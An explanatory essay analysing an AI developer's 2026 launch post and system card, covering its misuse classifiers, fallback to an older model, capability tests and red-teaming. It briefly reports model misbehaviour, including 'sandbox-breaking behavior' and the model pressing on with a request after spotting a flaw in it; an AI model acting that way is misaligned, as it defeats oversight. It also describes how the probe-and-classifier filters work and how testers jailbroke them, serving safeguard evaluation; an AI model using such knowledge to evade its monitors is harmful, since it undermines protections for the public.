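# Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Launch Post and Its Case for Misuse Classifiers

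## What did Anthropic announce, and what happens to a flagged request?

Claude Fable 5 is a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text and computer code. The American company Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June 2026. It belongs to a tier Anthropic calls Mythos-class, above the Opus models, which had been the strongest Claude models available to the public. Separate AI systems screen each conversation for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If one of them flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

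Anthropic gave its reasons in the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On the same day it published a system card, a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) runs to more than 300 pages, but section 1.5 refers readers to the post for the reasoning behind the cybersecurity, biology and chemistry classifiers. The main public statement of that reasoning is therefore a few paragraphs in a product announcement.

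Anthropic revised both documents after publishing them. It edited the post on launch day to credit Dyno Therapeutics with the material for a biology test, and it revised the card on 11 June and 25 June. Most of the corrections were small, but on 11 June Anthropic also rewrote part of section 1.5 because it had changed how one safeguard behaved. The models were offline from 12 June to 1 July, after a US government directive.

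### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic had announced the first Mythos-class model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April but had not released it to the public. The model was very good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, code that uses those flaws to break into systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. The programme began with roughly 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June.

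In April, Anthropic called wide deployment of Mythos-class models an "eventual goal" but said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model, where a failure would do less damage. Nine weeks later, it judged that it had met this condition. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) quoted Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, who attributed the timing to "us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

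In June, Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and differ only in their safeguards. Fable comes from the Latin *fabula*, "that which is told", which Anthropic describes as akin to the Greek *mythos*. Anyone can use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic also planned to give selected researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards. The post calls that version Mythos 5 in one place and Fable 5 with some safeguards removed in another, so it is easiest to think of "Mythos 5" as any copy of the model with at least one set of safeguards off.

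The split also affects how to read the system card. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to measure what the underlying model can do, and Fable 5 to measure what the public gets. An alarming score for Mythos 5 and an unremarkable one for Fable 5 can therefore both be accurate.

### What the classifiers do

A classifier here is a smaller AI system that checks requests to the main model and its answers and, when it detects possible misuse, stops the main model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds one. Staff write a set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, about which content is in scope. They then develop training data from the rules and train the classifier on it.

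The post lists three areas that the classifiers cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The card adds a fourth, work that would speed up frontier AI development. Anthropic says there that it worries about helping other developers build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards.

Fable 5 can also decline a request itself, as other Claude models can, and Anthropic tells developers to distinguish these refusals from classifier blocks. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

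### One flagged request, three routes

Suppose a network administrator asks Fable 5 to write a working exploit for a flaw in her company's server, so that she can persuade her employer to pay for an urgent repair. The cybersecurity classifier flags the request. (The administrator is invented, but exploit-building is a standard example in Anthropic's help page.) The result depends on where she typed the request.

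In the web, desktop and mobile apps, a flagged request goes automatically to the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and the app shows the user which model handled it. Anthropic calls this fallback. On the later help page, Anthropic adds that the conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back by hand. The original request remains in the conversation, so it may set off the classifier again if she switches back. She can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the chat until she edits her message or picks another model.

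The default is harsher in the API, the interface through which developers connect their own software to the model. The system blocks the request and returns a reason, and it sends the request to another model only if the developer has set that up. Based on Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developer documentation from shortly after the launch, the administrator's program would receive a reply marked as a success, with no content, a stop reason of "refusal" and the category "cyber". A program that checks only for error codes would miss the refusal.

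To avoid this, a developer can name up to three substitute models in the request. The API tries them in order and reports which one answered. If the classifier fires partway through a streamed answer (sent piece by piece), the substitute continues from the text already written; otherwise it starts from the beginning. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later turns of the conversation directly to the substitute, which saves paying for an attempt that would probably fail again. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, this automatic retry did not work at first, so developers there had to handle retries in their own software.

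Anthropic at first did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. It later began charging for such refusals in biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. A later edition of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass the safeguards and applies only to categories where the company measures few mistaken blocks.

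The third route covers "some Claude interfaces", which Anthropic doesn't name. Fallback to the latest Opus model is the default there, and nobody can configure it. The software records each fallback as an event.

The launch post oversimplifies these routes. It says that Opus 4.8 automatically handles flagged requests, which was true of the apps and the unnamed interfaces but not of the API by default. Fallback also doesn't guarantee an answer, because Opus has its own safety systems, which might also block the administrator's request for an exploit.

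### The argument for broad filters

The post's general case for the classifiers comes before its discussion of any single subject. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Mythos-class models give malicious users uplift, meaning help towards serious harm that those users could not have got from other sources.
2. Much advanced use of AI is dual use: the same request can serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one, depending on who sends it.
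3. Attackers have good reason to try to get past the safeguards, so the safeguards must be robust and their coverage broad.
4. Broad coverage will catch harmless requests.
5. For the people who send those requests, an answer from Opus 4.8 is better than a refusal.
6. So Anthropic should release the model now and narrow the filters later.

Testers can measure uplift, at least roughly, but the result depends on what they compare the model with. Anthropic mentions internet search engines, but attackers can also use other AI models. Those keep improving, so a claim of uplift that is true in June 2026 could be out of date a year later. In April, Anthropic itself expected that it would "not be long" before capabilities like those of Mythos Preview spread. If a rival releases an equally capable model without filters, blocking the same requests on Fable 5 protects people much less.

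The point about dual use is also factual and hard to dispute, since the administrator's request could match a criminal's word for word. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know this and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. However good it gets, a filter that judges only the text cannot reliably tell the administrator from the criminal. Checking who is asking can help, so the trusted access programmes give vetted users a version with some safeguards lifted.

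The post predicts that attackers will try hard because people can make money from cyberattacks, which seems like enough support. It barely explains why determined attackers make *broad* filters necessary. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published three weeks later, explains this with the idea of a safety margin. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

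The margin lowers the chance that the classifiers miss a harmful request. It also limits the harm from jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour, and with a wide margin, that behaviour is more likely to be harmless. A universal jailbreak, which lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards, would defeat the margin too. Anthropic concedes that preventing these completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. It now keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly for this purpose.

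A classifier can flag harmless requests (false positives) or miss harmful ones (false negatives). With any given classifier, moving the boundary to reduce one kind of error increases the other, so a company that wants to miss fewer harmful requests has to flag more harmless ones. Anthropic chose a much larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Penn called the approach "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). According to the launch post, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A better-trained classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once, which makes the plan to narrow the filters later credible.

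Anthropic calls falling back to Opus 4.8 "a far better experience" than a refusal, and for someone with an everyday question about biology it surely is. It is worth less to a professional who chose Fable 5, at twice the price of Opus 4.8, for the work that the filters catch. Fallback is safe only if Opus 4.8 cannot fulfill dangerous requests either. Axios reported that it lacks the reasoning ability for the high-risk ones. In any case, the public could already use Opus 4.8, so a malicious user gains nothing new by being switched to it.

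Anthropic could have waited to release the model. It later estimated that holding the model back until its safeguards had made much more progress would have delayed access by "weeks or months". That is not very long, and one could reasonably think the wait worth it. In the post, Anthropic justifies releasing sooner by saying that the models already help to secure critical software and develop new treatments. Nolan noted that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed paperwork for a stock market listing. A company in that position has its own reasons to prefer an earlier release, though this doesn't make Anthropic's argument wrong.

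The six steps also omit a premise that the whole case needs, which is that the classifiers work. In April, Anthropic already believed that its new model was dangerous in the wrong hands and that the same skills served attackers and defenders, but it withheld the model. By its own account, what changed by June was its confidence in the safeguards, which it now called "robust enough for a general release". If that judgment was wrong, the release was a bad idea even if all six steps are true.

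## Why did Anthropic block cybersecurity requests, and how well did the blocks hold?

In the launch post, Anthropic gave two reasons for blocking cybersecurity requests. First, Mythos-class models are skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, which makes attacks easier and cheaper. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of this skill. Second, the models can carry out several stages of an attack, such as scouting a target, breaking in and moving from one machine to the next. A filter that caught only requests for exploits would miss the other stages, so Anthropic designed the classifiers to cover offensive work in general.

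Anthropic's own risk rules left it some choice about whether to block cybersecurity requests. Its compliance framework has two tiers for cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known kinds of attack, but a large operation still needs people. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations alone and develop new methods as it goes. In the system card, Anthropic put Mythos 5 in Tier 1 and said it had "chosen" to add the blocks because the model did so well in tests. The case for the blocks therefore depends on what those tests measured.

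### What the model can do without the blocks

Anthropic ran its capability tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. The most striking result comes from an exploit-writing test that Anthropic built with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Each model received a set of crashes in Firefox 147, caused by flaws that Mozilla fixed in the next version, and had to turn one into a working attack that reads a secret and copies it to another folder. Scripts on a web page cannot normally do this, so a model that succeeds has taken control of the program running them.

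Each model had 250 attempts, five for each of 50 categories of crash. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 221 of them (88.4%), compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8, which more often gained only partial control. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines a compromised page, so these exploits would not be enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

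The two models scored much closer together on CyberGym, a public benchmark in which the model reads a description of a known flaw in an open-source program and has to reproduce it. With one try at each of 1,507 tasks, Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of the flaws and Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1%. Opus 4.8 is thus nearly as good at triggering a flaw described to it, but far worse at turning a flaw into a working exploit. Most of the added risk seems to come from the ability to write exploits.

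CyberGym probably understates the difference in bug-finding, though. Anthropic dropped it in September because scores had got too close to the maximum to be useful. In OSS-Fuzz, an internal test where the models look for flaws without hints, Mythos 5 crashed 80.0% of the targets and Opus 4.8 crashed 61.5%. That gap is much smaller than the tenfold one on Firefox.

The card's best evidence on multi-stage attacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated computer networks. The model completed an attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview. No model, including Mythos 5, has completed the attack on a similar network with some basic defences. Mythos 5 also made little progress against a simulated industrial control system. AISI judged that the model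 could attack small, weakly secured company networks once it was already inside. No defenders responded in these simulations, so a well-run company would be harder to attack.

### How the filter works

The cybersecurity filter has two stages. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading Fable 5's internal activations, the numbers that represent what the model is working on. This takes little extra computation because Fable 5 has already produced those numbers. The second stage is a separate language model that Anthropic has trained as a classifier. It takes more computation, so it checks only the traffic that the probe flags as suspicious. The system then combines the two outputs to decide whether to block the conversation.

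Anthropic modelled the design on its constitutional classifiers, which are filters it trains from a written set of rules. The card links to its work on a next-generation version. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the current system, introduced earlier in 2026, catches harmful prompts more reliably and costs much less to run.

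To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges and added variations that resembled the jailbreaks it most feared. It then repeatedly added new attacks from its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works mostly on its own, since these make large-scale abuse possible.

### Did the classifiers stop "any progress"?

The launch post claims that the classifiers prevent Fable 5 from "making any progress" on offensive tasks, and supports this with a graph of results from the Firefox test, OSS-Fuzz, CyberGym and a fourth test, CyScenarioBench. For these runs, Anthropic set Fable 5 to stop when a classifier flagged it, without handing over to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the classifiers. The graph therefore shows that Fable 5 is no use to someone who openly asks it for an attack, but it provides little evidence about someone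 who disguises the request, as Anthropic expects serious attackers to do.

Results on another benchmark, ExploitBench, complicate the claim because the classifiers typically stopped Fable 5 only after it had been working for a while. The benchmark measures how far a model gets towards a complete exploit for each of 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to Anthropic, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts (about 99%), but only after an average of 27 turns. A turn is one round of the model's work, and each attempt could run to 300 turns.

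Fable 5 had not necessarily done anything dangerous before the classifiers flagged it. Work on an exploit may well begin with reading code and running a program, which looks like ordinary software development. The figure shows that the classifiers nearly always catch an undisguised attempt eventually, but Anthropic did not report how far Fable 5 had got by then, so it is unclear how much help the user gets first. In normal use, Opus 4.8 could then continue the work Fable 5 had started. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 with fallback performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, but it gave no separate scores for that combination.

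### How hard were the blocks to get past?

The card also covers red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so a failure was probably due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill in the model. The table gives the main results at launch.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
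| Public bug bounty, run with the security company Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two successes, each limited to one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty, also with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single offensive questions within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks, but not reliably a complete one |
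| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days adapting earlier work, and about five more seeking a universal jailbreak | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |

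In the launch post, Anthropic highlights that contestants in its bug bounty spent "over 1,000 hours" without finding a universal jailbreak. In the card, it estimates the time as "on the order of" 1,000 hours, based on the number of attempts in the public contest. Those contestants attacked Opus 4.8, which had a similar filter, and the contest on Fable 5 itself was much smaller. Anthropic also acknowledges that contestants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A real attacker might be able to do both.

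AISI tested the safeguards that Anthropic launched, and its results are less reassuring. The post mentions AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak but omits that AISI's testers obtained answers to single offensive cybersecurity questions within hours. It does report that another, unnamed partner failed to get Fable 5 to comply with any of its harmful single requests. The findings are compatible because that partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, whereas AISI developed its own. AISI warned against judging the safeguards' strength by how long its testers took, since they had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test and were still working at the time of release.

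These results roughly fit Anthropic's stated expectation that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Its summary that jailbreaking Fable 5 is "extremely difficult, though not impossible" seems fair for universal jailbreaks but slightly overstates the difficulty of narrow ones, since a skilled team needed about a week or less to get something useful. Still, the automated attacker's drop from 57% to 5% is a large improvement over the model that anyone could already use.

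### Why Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days

Making jailbreaks slow and difficult only helps if Anthropic notices them while attackers are still working. One purpose of the 30-day retention rule is to make that possible. An attacker can spread a job over many sessions and accounts so that no single exchange looks alarming. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a system that checks each exchange and immediately discards it cannot link these exchanges. Stored traffic also helps reveal when someone has stolen a customer's login. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looks at it.

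Many business customers objected. Some had negotiated contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their data, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the new rule overrode those contracts for this traffic, with no way to opt out. The rule caused particular trouble for companies in regulated industries, which may have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts if a supplier stores their data. Some must also follow rules about who may read legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own staff, not Anthropic's, to review flagged conversations. In its June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic conceded that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers".

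Anthropic replied more fully when it launched Fable 5.1 in September, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price* described. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still look for patterns of misuse across sessions, but they send the warnings to the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models for their own internal applications without data retention.

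The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* help page still listed 30 days as the default minimum. The exemption is temporary, and the classifiers still screen exempt customers' traffic. But for now, Anthropic has given up the cross-session monitoring of those customers that it had called necessary. Large banks and hospitals are unlikely to launch cyberattacks themselves, but someone with a stolen login might, and Anthropic had said this was one of the cases that were hard to detect without monitoring.

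### What changed after launch

The first major change made the filter stricter. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and the government directive followed. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

In early July, Anthropic published a much more detailed account of what the classifiers should catch. It divided cyber requests into four categories:

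- **Prohibited use**, such as ransomware and malware, which offers far more to attackers than to defenders. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as writing exploits and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Fable 5 blocks this too, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic would allow much of this, but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
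- **Benign use**, such as secure coding and fixing known flaws. Any block here is a mistake or a cost of the margin.

The network administrator's request for an exploit falls into the high-risk category, however legitimate her purpose. Finding flaws is harder to classify, because defenders need to find them before they can fix them. Anthropic initially aimed to block only the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss, but the margin blocked much more. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued that defenders could keep pace with attackers once everyone could use such a model to check their own code. The blocks weakened this argument, one of the main ones for a wide release, because most defenders whose work is blocked get Opus 4.8, which they already had.

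Fable 5.1 partly fixed this. According to the system card of 1 September, Anthropic now lets all users look for flaws in source code. It still blocks them from doing so in compiled programs, because attackers more often lack the source code. The test results support relaxing the rule on finding flaws while keeping the one on exploits. Mythos 5.1 was no better at finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz than Opus 5, a newer public model (78.7% against 79.4%), but it wrote working Firefox exploits in 98.0% of attempts, against 52.4% for Opus 5. Those figures may also explain why flagged cyber requests still went to the older Opus 4.8, which managed only 8.8%.

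Fable 5.1 also blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5, although it remained stricter than Opus 5. The underlying model was still in Tier 1, but Anthropic said it was getting closer to Tier 2. In new tests, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and could not get a working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, its testers got one with help from a second, weaker model, which Anthropic said supplied the critical steps. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use.

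Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The term comes from a draft scale it published in July, which rates a jailbreak by how much new ability it gives attackers, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and use. The rating depends on what other tools can do at the time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 but would rate zero today, because every scanner now detects it.

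The latest version, Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still blocks penetration testing and exploit-writing, and Opus 4.8 still answers the cyber requests it flags. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1. A lower count could mean that the classifiers make fewer mistakes or that they miss more attacks. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

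## Why were almost all biology and chemistry requests blocked?

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's recent models had biology and chemistry classifiers that covered only a narrow set of questions about weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic decided to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including many with no apparent connection to weapons. The cybersecurity classifiers were meant to separate offensive work from ordinary programming, but Anthropic postponed making a similar distinction in biology until after the launch.

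In the post, Anthropic said it was "no longer certain" that the narrow filter was enough, because it worried that well-resourced malicious actors would seek its models' help with highly risky biological research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

The post contains plenty of evidence for the second reason, mostly in other sections, where it is presented as good news. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. In blind comparisons, its scientists preferred the model's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a product to sell. But if the results are even roughly right, the model is useful to anyone doing advanced biology, including people who want to cause harm.

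The evidence about malicious actors is thinner. In August, Anthropic cited the US intelligence agencies' 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. That shows such actors exist, but not that they want to use Claude. In September, Anthropic said it had found cases where people could have used its systems to help develop biological weapons. NDTV's *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans* reported some scepticism about the claim.

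### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's risk rules set two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain *known* weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team working on *new* weapons could use it in place of the world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

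In the system card, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model, as it had earlier models. It acknowledged that this threshold is hard to judge with full confidence, but the test results gave little reason to loosen precautions. On a set of virology questions that include images, for example, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.221.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success, and that it might already replace a top specialist in a few areas. Anthropic rated the overall risk of a catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any of its earlier models.

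The two thresholds help explain why the filter became so broad. A novice who wants a known weapon has to ask about that weapon, and a narrow filter can target those questions. A well-funded team working on something new could ask questions that look like ordinary research. Anthropic's August examples show how hard it is to tell such questions from legitimate ones. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from studying toxic components of snake venom. If dangerous requests can look like legitimate research, blocking most of the field is a crude but fairly reliable way to catch them.

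The filter does less against the most capable attackers. Anthropic acknowledged in the card that a sophisticated state could have "a significant chance" of getting at the unfiltered model if it tried hard, for example by stealing the weights, though Anthropic did not think such states were prioritising this. A classifier is useless once someone has their own copy, so the broad filter mainly protects against groups that have money and some expertise but cannot break into Anthropic.

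### The viral-shell test

The post's main example of dangerous scientific ability involves adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), harmless viruses that gene therapies use to carry DNA into a patient's cells. Researchers modify the virus's outer shell to make better therapies, but some modifications stop the shell from assembling. Anthropic gave its models 1,000 unpublished modified shells from Dyno Therapeutics and asked for the probability that each would assemble.

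The score measures how well a model ranks the shells. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen working shell a higher probability than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For comparison, Anthropic used ESM-2, a protein language model that learns patterns from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns them from text.

Anthropic stressed in the post that Mythos-class models beat such specialised models through biological reasoning alone, without any training for the task. This is true, but it is a weak reason to treat Mythos 5 differently from other models, because every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 beat the ESM-2 baseline, according to the card. That includes Opus 4.8, so if the concern were a model's ability to beat ESM-2, falling back to Opus 4.8 would not remove it.

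A variation on the test provides better evidence. Anthropic gave the models a public dataset of AAV shells and told them to train their own protein model on it. The dataset came from a different type of AAV, so a model that relied on it too heavily could go wrong. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 all did worse with this data than they had by reasoning alone, and worse than the ESM-2 baseline. Mythos Preview also did worse than before, but by a smaller margin. Mythos 5 did about as well as before, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgment. That seems reasonable, and the skill matters in real research, where the available data often fits the problem only partly.

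Even so, predicting assembly is a small part of designing a virus. Anthropic calls assembly the simplest trait to predict in this setting and describes the test as an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient". The test also had no human scores for comparison.

Another test from Dyno compared the models with people. The models received RNA sequences with scores for an unknown property, and had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Since 2018, Dyno has given this task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. On average, Mythos 5 predicted better than the person at the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any human's. Its design scores were about the same as those of Mythos Preview.

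The models might do even better with more resources. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the successor model, criticised the resource limits in this test. The model could use up to one million tokens (the small units of text that models process), which cost about $50, while the reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources. Mythos 5 had the same limit.

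### The plant-disease exercise

Anthropic's strongest piece of evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise about protecting crops. It paired each of six PhD biologists with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to use Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered strain of the fungus that causes rice blast. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and two of those were world-leading experts on rice blast resistance or the fungus itself. The other three were general microbiologists.

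Independent experts graded the plans. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI, with an average of 72.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had apparently cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

Six teams are too few to establish that. If the two groups were equally good and luck decided the ranking, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. So the result is poor evidence that generalists do better with the model, and it could easily have missed a modest advantage for specialists. The generalists may simply have had more skilled partners. All six teams used Mythos 5, so the exercise does not show how far behind the generalists would have been without it. The 40 to 95 days are the graders' estimate, since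 no team did the work unaided.

Anthropic's worry about the result is still understandable, because CB-2 is about replacing scarce specialists. Biologists from outside the field produced plans that experts preferred to the specialists' own.

The other human tests showed the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5 below CB-2. It was good at combining and extending published knowledge but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered novel. It tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work. It also showed poor judgment, presenting optimistic plans that reviewers repeatedly made it revise and sometimes going ahead with a request after identifying a flaw in it. In a trial where five teams of three planned catastrophic scenarios, participants reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

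Anthropic thought that users could fix some of the model's other faults, such as invented citations, with better prompts and software. It could not check before launch whether the model's biological designs would work in practice. It gave less weight to high test scores because AI systems usually do worse in real settings than on well-defined tasks, and because getting the best results from the model still took a lot of expertise.

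The post gives no example specific to chemistry, so the reasons for blocking it are mostly in the card. Seven PhD chemists who worked with the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet. Specialist testers rated its help in chemistry above the median for biology, and close to specialist level in a few areas. But it made arithmetic errors, could not reliably write molecules in standard notation, and presented invented quantities as confidently as real ones. These results support some caution about chemistry, but it is hard to see why they would require blocking most of the subject.

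The LessWrong reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the later Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. But they objected that this verdict depended on the subjective judgments of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risk. The verdict on Mythos 5 has a similar weakness because it also rests largely on expert judgment. If that judgment was too optimistic, the broad filter was more important than Anthropic claimed.

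### What "less than 5% of sessions" means

The 5% figure in Anthropic's launch post made the disruption to users look small. It comes from early data, covers all the classifiers together and counts both correct and mistaken blocks, so it doesn't measure how often harmless requests were flagged. It is also a poor guide to how any particular group of users was affected, because an average over all sessions depends mainly on what most people use the model for.

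Suppose people hold 1,000 sessions with Fable 5, and 30 of them concern biology. Of those 30, 29 fall back to Opus 4.8, and another 15 sessions fall back for other reasons. In total, 44 sessions fall back, or 4.4%. Anthropic could truthfully report that fewer than 5% of sessions fall back, even though only one of the 30 biology sessions ran without interruption.

The real situation may have been close to this. In August, Anthropic said it had launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked". If that is right, and fewer than 5% of all sessions involved a fallback, then biology made up at most about 5% of sessions. The average fallback rate could therefore be low even though biologists had almost all their biology queries blocked.

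The filter blocked at least one question simple enough for a school textbook. The day after the launch, Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched him to a weaker model. By the time he published his article, the same question got a normal answer. This single case doesn't show how common such errors were.

Anthropic's August announcement suggests that this result was not an anomaly. The uses Anthropic expected to improve included interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms, learning biology, and clinical work by healthcare professionals. These are ordinary reasons to consult a chatbot, and Fable 5 had often been unavailable for them for two months.

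Press accounts differed on how much the blocking mattered to launch-day critics. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* attributed a backlash among AI researchers to the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Understanding AI instead attributed the immediate outcry to a hidden safeguard on AI development.

False positives affected other work too. In a note to its benchmark results, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explained that in two tests, Fable 5 scored zero on any task where its safeguards intervened. The tests covered general computer use and business workflows, and neither was a test of hacking or biology. Anthropic also said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Elsewhere the announcement described this as 60% fewer false positives,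 but part of the drop came from a rule change that let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws. The classifiers may also have become more accurate, but the 60% figure does not separate the two effects.

### The August update

On 7 August, Anthropic changed the filter in response to complaints about blocked biology requests. It said it had known the launch version would frustrate legitimate users, but had accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

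The dates roughly support Anthropic's estimate that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Anthropic produced that classifier 59 days after the launch, and the models were offline for 19 of those days, so releasing early gave everyone outside biology about 40 extra days of use. A delay might have lasted longer than two months, because Anthropic planned to use stored traffic from the public model to find and reduce false positives. Whether the extra days justified the broad block depends on the user's field. Programmers got a better model sooner, while biologists could still use Opus 4.8 as before.

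To narrow the classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind it and described many harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the new classifier misses little, roughly six out of seven biology fallbacks under the old one were for requests Anthropic was now willing to allow.

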